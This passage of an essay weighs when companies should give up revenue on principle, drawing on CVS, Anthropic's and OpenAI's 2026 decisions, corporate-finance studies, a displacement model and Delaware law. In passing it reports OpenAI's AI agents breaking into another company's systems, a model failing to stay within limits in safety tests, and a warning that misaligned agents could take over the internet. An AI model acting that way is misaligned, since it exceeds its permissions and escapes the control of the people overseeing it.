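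Anthropic was refusing to take part in particular harms, and it would still profit from military work on terms it could accept. The refusal may have appealed to staff and some customers. But it is better evidence of conviction than the promise about advertising, because Anthropic couldn't know how far the government would go and kept its position after finding out.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

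In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations.

OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the lost revenue. It was earning roughly $4.2 billion a month by October. If the new model would have raised that by 5%, each month without it would cost about $210 million. The true figure could be much lower, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, or higher if many of them moved to a rival.

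OpenAI was also trying to raise money from investors, and its AI agents had already broken into another company's systems that summer. Another break-in could have cost it far more than a missed launch. Still, as with the training pauses that summer, someone had to accept a visible loss to avoid an uncertain one. The staff in the invented example of a shipping bonus had little reason to do that.

The decision didn't change OpenAI's incentives, since its staff and investors will gain just as much from the next release. That release may be soon, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* already anticipated GPT-6.2 in late October. If OpenAI has fixed the problem by then, it will have lost a few months of extra sales. But the first delay will have achieved very little if OpenAI can't afford a second and releases a model with the same fault.

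### How much the companies gave up

| Decision | Incentive afterwards | Known cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS ends tobacco sales | Removed | About $2 billion a year | 1.6% |
| Anthropic rules out advertisements | Prevented | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers | Remains | Perhaps $200–300 million a year | 4–7% in 2025 |
| Anthropic refuses two military uses | Remains | Contract worth $200 million, plus unknown losses | At least part of 4% in 2025 |
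| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Remains | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta limits losses from fighting scams | Remains | Up to about $135 million in six months | Up to 0.15% |

None of the known costs threatened the company that paid them. CVS and Anthropic also advertised the two decisions that removed or prevented an incentive. An incentive that a company removes for publicity is still gone, but these decisions are weak evidence of what either company would do if the cost were 30% of its revenue and the public wouldn't find out.

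Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, written by an engineer who used to recommend Anthropic, takes this criticism further. It points out that Anthropic kept its promise to pause dangerous development while investors valued the company at up to $183 billion, but had dropped it when they valued the company at $380 billion. The engineer admits that the dates can't show that money caused the change. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in the month it dropped the promise, when it had a great deal to lose. The criticism fits the promise to pause much better than the military dispute.

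### Why success stories are poor evidence

People who favour giving up revenue like to mention CVS because it prospered. Suppose 100 companies give up a source of income for ethical reasons, and 20 do well afterwards while 80 do badly. If journalists write about ten of the successes and two of the failures, someone who reads all 12 stories will see a success rate of 83% and may conclude that companies usually do well after giving up revenue, when only 20% of them did.

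Failures are hard to find partly because they are recorded as something else. If a small company turns away its largest customer on principle and closes a year later, the records will probably show only that it ran out of money. GSK is an exception because it announced both the end of its individual sales targets and their partial return.

Researchers can easily miss failures too. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, McDaniel and Malone (2011) studied three grocery stores and four pharmacies that had voluntarily stopped selling tobacco within the previous seven years. They interviewed owners and staff and observed the businesses, which is a good way to learn why people made the decision. But this required shops that were still open, so a pharmacy that gave up cigarettes and then went bankrupt couldn't have taken part.

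Even with a complete list of companies, it would be hard to tell whether giving up revenue helped them, because companies may give it up when they are already doing well. CVS could give up $2 billion because its prescription business was growing, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers in a year when its revenue rose twelvefold. Both would probably have done well anyway. Walgreens, CVS's main competitor, kept selling cigarettes, and its sales also rose in 2014.

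A better study would select companies when they announced they were giving up revenue, before the results were known. It would match each with a similar company that kept the revenue, follow both for several years, and include companies that closed in the results. No such study appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from research on whether executives under short-term pressure make worse decisions for their companies.

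### What executives do under short-term pressure

The best-known survey is *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal. They surveyed 401 financial executives at American companies and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some of the company's long-term value to make its earnings look smoother. Most of these would accept only a small loss, but about a quarter of everyone surveyed would accept a moderate one.

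The researchers also asked what executives would do if their company was about to miss its earnings target for the quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and most of the executives contacted didn't reply. But people seldom exaggerate how willing they are to damage their own company, so the true figures may well be higher. Companies evidently make sacrifices quite often, but they usually sacrifice future value for current earnings. An executive who wants to give up revenue for a principle is asking colleagues to do the reverse.

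Executives often receive shares that they can't sell for several years. When the shares vest, the executive becomes free to sell them and so has a strong reason to want a high share price. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, compared companies' investment in periods when many of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest with periods when few were.

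Investment in research and equipment grew more slowly when chief executives had more equity vesting. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2013, research spending grew less at companies whose chief executives were at the 75th percentile for vesting than at companies where they were at the 25th. The difference was 0.11% of a company's total assets, or $11 million for a company with $10 billion in assets. That is more than a third of the average growth in research spending.

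This is fairly good evidence that the shares caused the cuts, because boards had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, without knowing what investment opportunities the company would have. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since companies also waste money on research. The findings concern chief executives, but Anthropic's employees may feel similar pressure shortly before they can sell most of their shares.

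In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal tested whether paying executives for long-term results helps the company. They collected 808 proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results, which shareholders of American companies voted on between 1997 and 2012. Companies that adopt such pay may differ from others in many ways, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Flammer and Bansal concentrated on close votes. A company where 51% of votes favoured the proposal is probably very similar to one where 49% did, so whether the proposal passed was almost random.

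On the day of the vote, share prices rose about 1.1% more at companies where a proposal narrowly passed than at companies where one narrowly failed. Profitability at the companies that passed a proposal fell slightly at first and then improved. These companies also invested more in innovation and in their relationships with employees, customers and other stakeholders.

Unlike the CVS example, this evidence includes companies that did badly afterwards. But it applies only to companies where shareholders were almost evenly divided, and few votes were that close. It also concerns the timing of pay, and none of the companies had to give up a product or a customer. Deferring an executive's shares, even for a long time, gives her no reason to prevent harm that would never affect the share price.

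## Deciding whether to give up revenue

A leader deciding whether to close a particular business has to rely on estimates, some of which will be rough, because she can't get the answer from a study. Taking the questions in order helps, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. Try cheaper remedies. If an independent reviewer or a different bonus would remove most of the danger, the company may not need to leave the business.
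2. Estimate the profit forgone. Revenue overstates the cost, because leaving also saves money. A business with $400 million in revenue and $300 million in avoidable costs earns only $100 million, and the company loses less than that if the staff can do profitable work elsewhere.
3. Estimate the harm and who bears it. Only the harm that the business adds should count. If the yearly chance of a disastrous decision is 3% with the business and 2% without it, the business adds 1%.
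4. Ask whether leaving will be harder later. A company can afford to wait for better evidence only if it will still be able to act on it.
5. Estimate displacement, the share of the business that rivals would take. How carefully they would run it matters as much as how much they would take.
6. Check that the company would survive. If it earns $60 million a year in total and gives up $100 million, it will lose $40 million a year, and $200 million in cash will last five years. Debts and fixed contracts may shorten that.
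7. Decide how outsiders can verify the promise. They need to know what would break it, who will check, and what records the checker can see.

### A worked example

Suppose a business line earns a company $100 million a year in profit, but each year it also has a 1% chance of distorting a decision in a way that causes $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, twice the profit. If nobody else took over the business, giving it up would be worthwhile if the yearly chance were above 0.5%.

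The company should still look for a cheaper option than leaving the business. Suppose an independent reviewer would cost $10 million a year and reduce the chance from 1% to 0.4%, averting $120 million of expected harm. Leaving would avert only another $80 million and cost another $90 million, so the company should hire the reviewer and stay. But if the reviewer lost influence and the chance rose above 0.45%, leaving would again be the better choice.

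These calculations count harm to everyone. If the company bears only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $20 million a year, and leaving would make it $80 million worse off. A company worth $5 billion also couldn't pay for $20 billion of damage. So leaders should agree on whose losses to count before they argue about the numbers.

### When rivals take the business

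Suppose rivals would take a share *f* of the business and cause twice as much harm per unit of business as the company does. If they took all of it, they would cause $400 million of expected harm a year. Leaving would therefore avert $200 million − $400 million × *f* of expected harm a year.

If rivals took 10% of the business, leaving would avert $160 million of harm. At 25%, it would avert $100 million, which equals the lost profit, and above that the lost profit would exceed the harm averted. At 50%, leaving would avert no harm, and above 50% it would increase the total.

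The next table shows how the answer changes with the other guesses. Each entry is the largest share that rivals could take without making it unprofitable to leave.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Rivals half as harmful | Rivals equally harmful | Rivals twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.75% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 2% | Always pays | 75% | 38% |
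| 4% | Always pays | 88% | 44% |

When rivals are twice as harmful, the limit never reaches 50%, however likely the disaster. A leader frightened by the size of a harm would make it more likely by leaving if careless rivals took most of the business. When rivals are equally harmful, any fall in total business reduces harm. Cigarettes are equally harmful whichever shop sells them, so CVS did some good if even a few of its customers quit.

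The answer is also easy to bias, because a small change in the displacement estimate can reverse it. Leaving is worth $20 million a year at 20% displacement but costs $20 million at 30%. The company could ask someone who doesn't benefit from the business to estimate displacement before seeing the break-even figure. Useful evidence includes how many customers left after past price rises, where they went, and whether rivals have room for more.

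### Harm that rivals would not replace

The formula assumes that all the harm follows the customers to a rival, but some of it may come from the business's effect on the company's other decisions. For example, a large customer's money might make executives careless about testing an unreleased model that only their company has. A rival that wins the customer doesn't get that model. The rival's own decisions may get worse, but perhaps not by much if it already has many such customers.

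Suppose $150 million of the $200 million in expected harm is of this kind, and only $50 million would move to rivals and double. Leaving then averts $200 million − $100 million × *f*. Even if rivals took the whole business, leaving would avert $100 million, which equals the lost profit. The limit has risen from 25% to 100%, though the total harm and the rivals' behaviour are unchanged.

Even if rivals take over the business a company gives up, leaving also avoids accidents during the company's own training and testing, and the damage from breaking its own promises. A rival may have accidents too, but it would have had most of them anyway. A leader should therefore ask how much *extra* harm rivals would do because her company had left.

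Some people also think it is wrong to take part in serious harm even if someone else would do the same. The calculation leaves this out. Anyone who holds this view should say so rather than choose a low figure for displacement to get the answer she wants.

### The case for acting early

A profitable business tends to become harder to leave. Suppose one line of business earns $100 million a year and grows by 50% annually, while the rest of the company earns a steady $900 million. Leaving that line would cost the company a tenth of its profit today and almost half in five years.

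The best argument for waiting is that the company can learn whether the business is dangerous. If it turns out to be harmless, leaving early would have given up revenue for nothing. This is a good reason to wait if the company would really leave once it found the business was dangerous.

Whether a company should try a risky business depends on how likely it is to leave if the business proves dangerous. Suppose a new business has an even chance of being safe or dangerous. If it is safe, it is worth $100 million a year. If it is dangerous, it does $300 million more harm each year than it earns. Ignoring any harm during the trial, a company that was certain to leave a dangerous business should try it. A company that would never leave should stay out, because on average the business would do $100 million more harm a year than it earned. Trying the business is worthwhile only if the chance of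 leaving a dangerous one is above two-thirds. Executives estimating that chance should remember that the people deciding later will have bonuses and forecasts that depend on staying.

Precommitment can raise that probability. A company can put a promise in its charter, so that changing it requires a shareholder vote, or sign a contract that lets an outsider enforce the promise. It can also avoid building what it would need to break the promise, such as an advertising sales team.

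The drawback of precommitment is that it binds a company even when the promise turns out to be a mistake. But a promise does little to bind a company that can change it at once, as Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework shows. A sensible compromise is to let the company change the promise only with 12 months' public notice. A leader could then correct a bad rule, but she couldn't abandon a good one to make up for weak sales this quarter.

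Giving up revenue can also win the trust of staff and customers. If that trust were worth $30 million a year in new business and lower hiring costs, leaving would cost only $70 million, and the limit on displacement would rise from 25% to 32.5%. Giving up revenue may also influence rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to mention it to the employers they turned down. He says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

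This is his own impression, and he has a stake in it being true. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the effect in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it helps recruitment. A sacrifice that obviously pays for itself also does little to build trust, because staff learn little from it about what the company would do when one didn't.

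The strongest argument for acting early is that some harm can't be undone. A company that leaves a business by mistake can usually return, at a cost, but people may die if it wrongly stays. Years without a disaster may also give false reassurance, as they did with the space shuttle.

Taken too far, this argument would rule out almost every business, since someone can imagine most of them causing a catastrophe. It also counts against leaving a business, because a less careful rival could cause the same irreversible harm. Leaders should therefore consider it only when people can describe how the harm would happen and explain why leaving would make it less likely.

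### The case against

The most serious objection is that less careful rivals would gain. AI researchers and bloggers argued about this in November 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think that a company building dangerous AI should stop whether or not its rivals do, and that its employees should quit.

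Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* sets out Alexander's argument before answering it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is for developers that take the danger seriously to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. He argues that if those developers stop and their most worried employees leave, the least worried people will build the technology.

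Mowshowitz accepts that the world should prepare for a pause to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts it follows that any particular person or company should carry on. A few resignations might raise the alarm without weakening the careful developers much, so the overall effect of resigning is unclear. He also rejects the idea that doing something harmful is acceptable because someone else would do it.

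Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as openly racing to win. In both cases, developers who believe they are the good guys build powerful AI as fast as they can, so that they have more room to do good before the bad guys catch up.

Buterin's criticism points to a weakness in how companies use the displacement argument. If five developers all keep going because each thinks it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. A company that relies on the argument should show that it is more careful than the rivals that would take its business, using evidence those rivals would accept. If it can, the argument is still sound. In the worked example, leaving would be irresponsible if careless rivals were sure to take 80% of the business and all the harm would move with it.

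Another objection is that the lost profit might have paid for safety work. Suppose the company spends $20 million of the $100 million on safety research, and each dollar prevents $3 of harm. Leaving would then cost $140 million, made up of $80 million in other profit and $60 million in lost protection. The limit on displacement would fall from 25% to 15%.

But a company that gives up revenue still chooses which spending to cut. If safety research is valuable enough to justify keeping the revenue, the company should protect it and cut something else. Executives who say that a business pays for safety should be able to say how much of its profit goes to safety, and whether that amount rises when the profit does.

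Another fair criticism is that all these numbers are guesses, so an analyst can get almost any answer by changing the chance of disaster, its size, the displacement or the rivals' carelessness. A decision to keep the business also relies on guesses, though the company may never have written them down.

A leader can often decide without precise figures. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is between 0.75% and 2%, and that rivals would be twice as harmful. According to the table, she should leave if displacement would be below 17% and stay if it would be above 38%. Between those figures the answer depends on both guesses, so better information is worth paying for. If every plausible combination gives the same answer, further research would only delay the decision.

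The last objection is that giving up revenue can be self-serving. It can bring a company publicity, damage a rival or delay regulation, and executives may enjoy the praise while shareholders bear the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers such an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's conduct over a draft bill. Amodei listed costly choices such as very strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to the Mythos model and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included about $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

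Amodei admitted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them were schemes, but he believes other considerations forced the company's decision in several cases. A selfish motive doesn't undo the good a decision does, but a board can check for one by asking whether it would make the same choice if nobody outside the company heard about it.

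### What Anthropic offered to do alone

Amodei's essays on slowing AI development show how one company separated the promises it would make alone from those it would make only with others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

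Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also said that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's help.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes an agreement to pause at a danger threshold among the ways developers could usefully work together, but argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them, even if the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Antitrust law explains why developers hesitate to make agreements with each other, but it doesn't stop a company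 from slowing down by itself.

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He suggested that the law set it at 60 to 90 days at first, and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own without a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the 14 days could grow over time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay to the model "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

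In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. He assumes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer control them, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

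Anthropic's wait may also be too short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. The waits Amodei recommends for everyone might therefore provide the time he wants, but the one Anthropic has adopted would add less than three months. Both delays could be shorter in practice, because researchers can make progress with older models while they wait.

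Displacement can justify part of the gap. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days, its rivals would gain ground. Amodei believes the leading company has the most influence over the others' safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field and that a company in second place still has some influence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, so a waiting period would restrict the work it considers most important to its business.

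But some of the danger Amodei describes comes from Anthropic's own models, and displacement doesn't affect that danger. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if OpenAI's accident had happened to it, and that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Whatever OpenAI did, a longer wait would give Anthropic more time to find such faults in a model before using it to build the next one.

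Anthropic has large cash reserves and could probably afford a longer wait. The greater risk is that it would fall behind and lose customers, staff and influence. To justify choosing 14 days over 30 or 60, it would need to estimate how much ground it would lose with each extra week and what its rivals would do with the advantage.

A company deciding whether to give up revenue should also allow for rivals copying it. OpenAI's matching promise on evaluators suggests that acting first can reduce displacement. But that promise cost little revenue compared with a 60-day wait, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals would match a more expensive one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that voluntary standards would work better with permanent evaluators to verify them. This is a good reason to begin with evaluators, since a developer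 is more likely to slow down if it can tell whether its rivals have too.

Outsiders will also need to check the 14-day promise. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", so someone has to decide which models those are. The 14 days start when training ends, and the wording Häggström quotes doesn't mention nearly finished versions that researchers might use before then. Evaluators could settle both questions if they saw the training dates and the records of who used each model. But Mowshowitz says developers have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

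### What Delaware law allows directors to do

Delaware law gives directors some freedom not to maximise profit, although directors sometimes say that the law forces them to. Anthropic, OpenAI and most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. But under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a proper decision if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. A judge will very rarely ask whether closing a profitable business was wise. The directors in the worked example could say that leaving would prevent lawsuits, protect the company's reputation and help it keep good staff, and they wouldn't have to prove that the shareholders would end up better off.

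Directors would be in more legal danger if they announced that shareholders would lose money and get nothing in return. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder. The directors wanted to protect the site's practice of putting its community before profit. The judge said that directors of a for-profit corporation can't adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise its economic value for shareholders, but he didn't order Craigslist to charge its users more.

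The freedom has other limits. When directors sell control of a company, they must usually seek the best price reasonably available. They can't knowingly break the law, even when that would be profitable. They must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important safety risks. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

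Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. They can therefore say openly that they are giving up shareholders' money to protect the public. Their decision is safe in court if they were informed, they had no conflict of interest, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

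The same freedom protects directors who keep the revenue. A public benefit corporation could keep the $100 million business after considering the harm to outsiders, and a court would probably accept that. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors weighed profit against harm, so members of the public who might be harmed can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors therefore have very little excuse for saying the law gave them no choice, but the law seldom makes them give up revenue.

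### Whose money it is

The American economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against directors using this freedom in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He argued that executives work for the shareholders, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected her.

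Friedman did not object to spending that helps the company in the long run, even if executives describe it as social responsibility. He would probably have accepted CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco if it won the company enough health care contracts. He would object to giving up $100 million a year for a benefit that went entirely to outsiders, because shareholders who care about those people could donate the profit themselves.

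Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in a 2017 article, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They agree that a company should serve its shareholders, but point out that shareholders care about more than money. People who buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee for ethical reasons still have those concerns when they buy shares.

The disagreement depends on whether shareholders can do the good themselves as cheaply as the company can. Friedman's advice works for a $1 million gift to a museum, because shareholders can give the money themselves. But suppose a company saves $1 million by polluting a river that would cost $5 million to clean. The shareholders can't undo the damage with the money they received, and most of them might have preferred a clean river. Hart and Zingales argue that a company should take account of such preferences when it can prevent harm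 more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it and when the law hasn't already dealt with the problem.

The business in the worked example looks more like the river than the museum. To make up for the expected damage, shareholders would have to give the $100 million to a charity that prevented at least $2 of harm per dollar. Such charities may exist, but none could bring back people killed in a disaster. If rivals would take over a quarter of the business, however, leaving would avert only $100 million of harm, and shareholders could do as much good by taking the profit and giving it to an ordinary charity.

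Friedman's objection still has force, because an executive may mistake her own preferences for the shareholders'. Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. This would answer the complaint that nobody elected the executive. But many people own shares through funds that vote for them, and in a company like Anthropic the founders would decide the result. The people who would suffer most of the $20 billion in harm would have no vote unless they owned shares. They would have to rely on the law, or on the consciences of people who profit from the business, to protect them.
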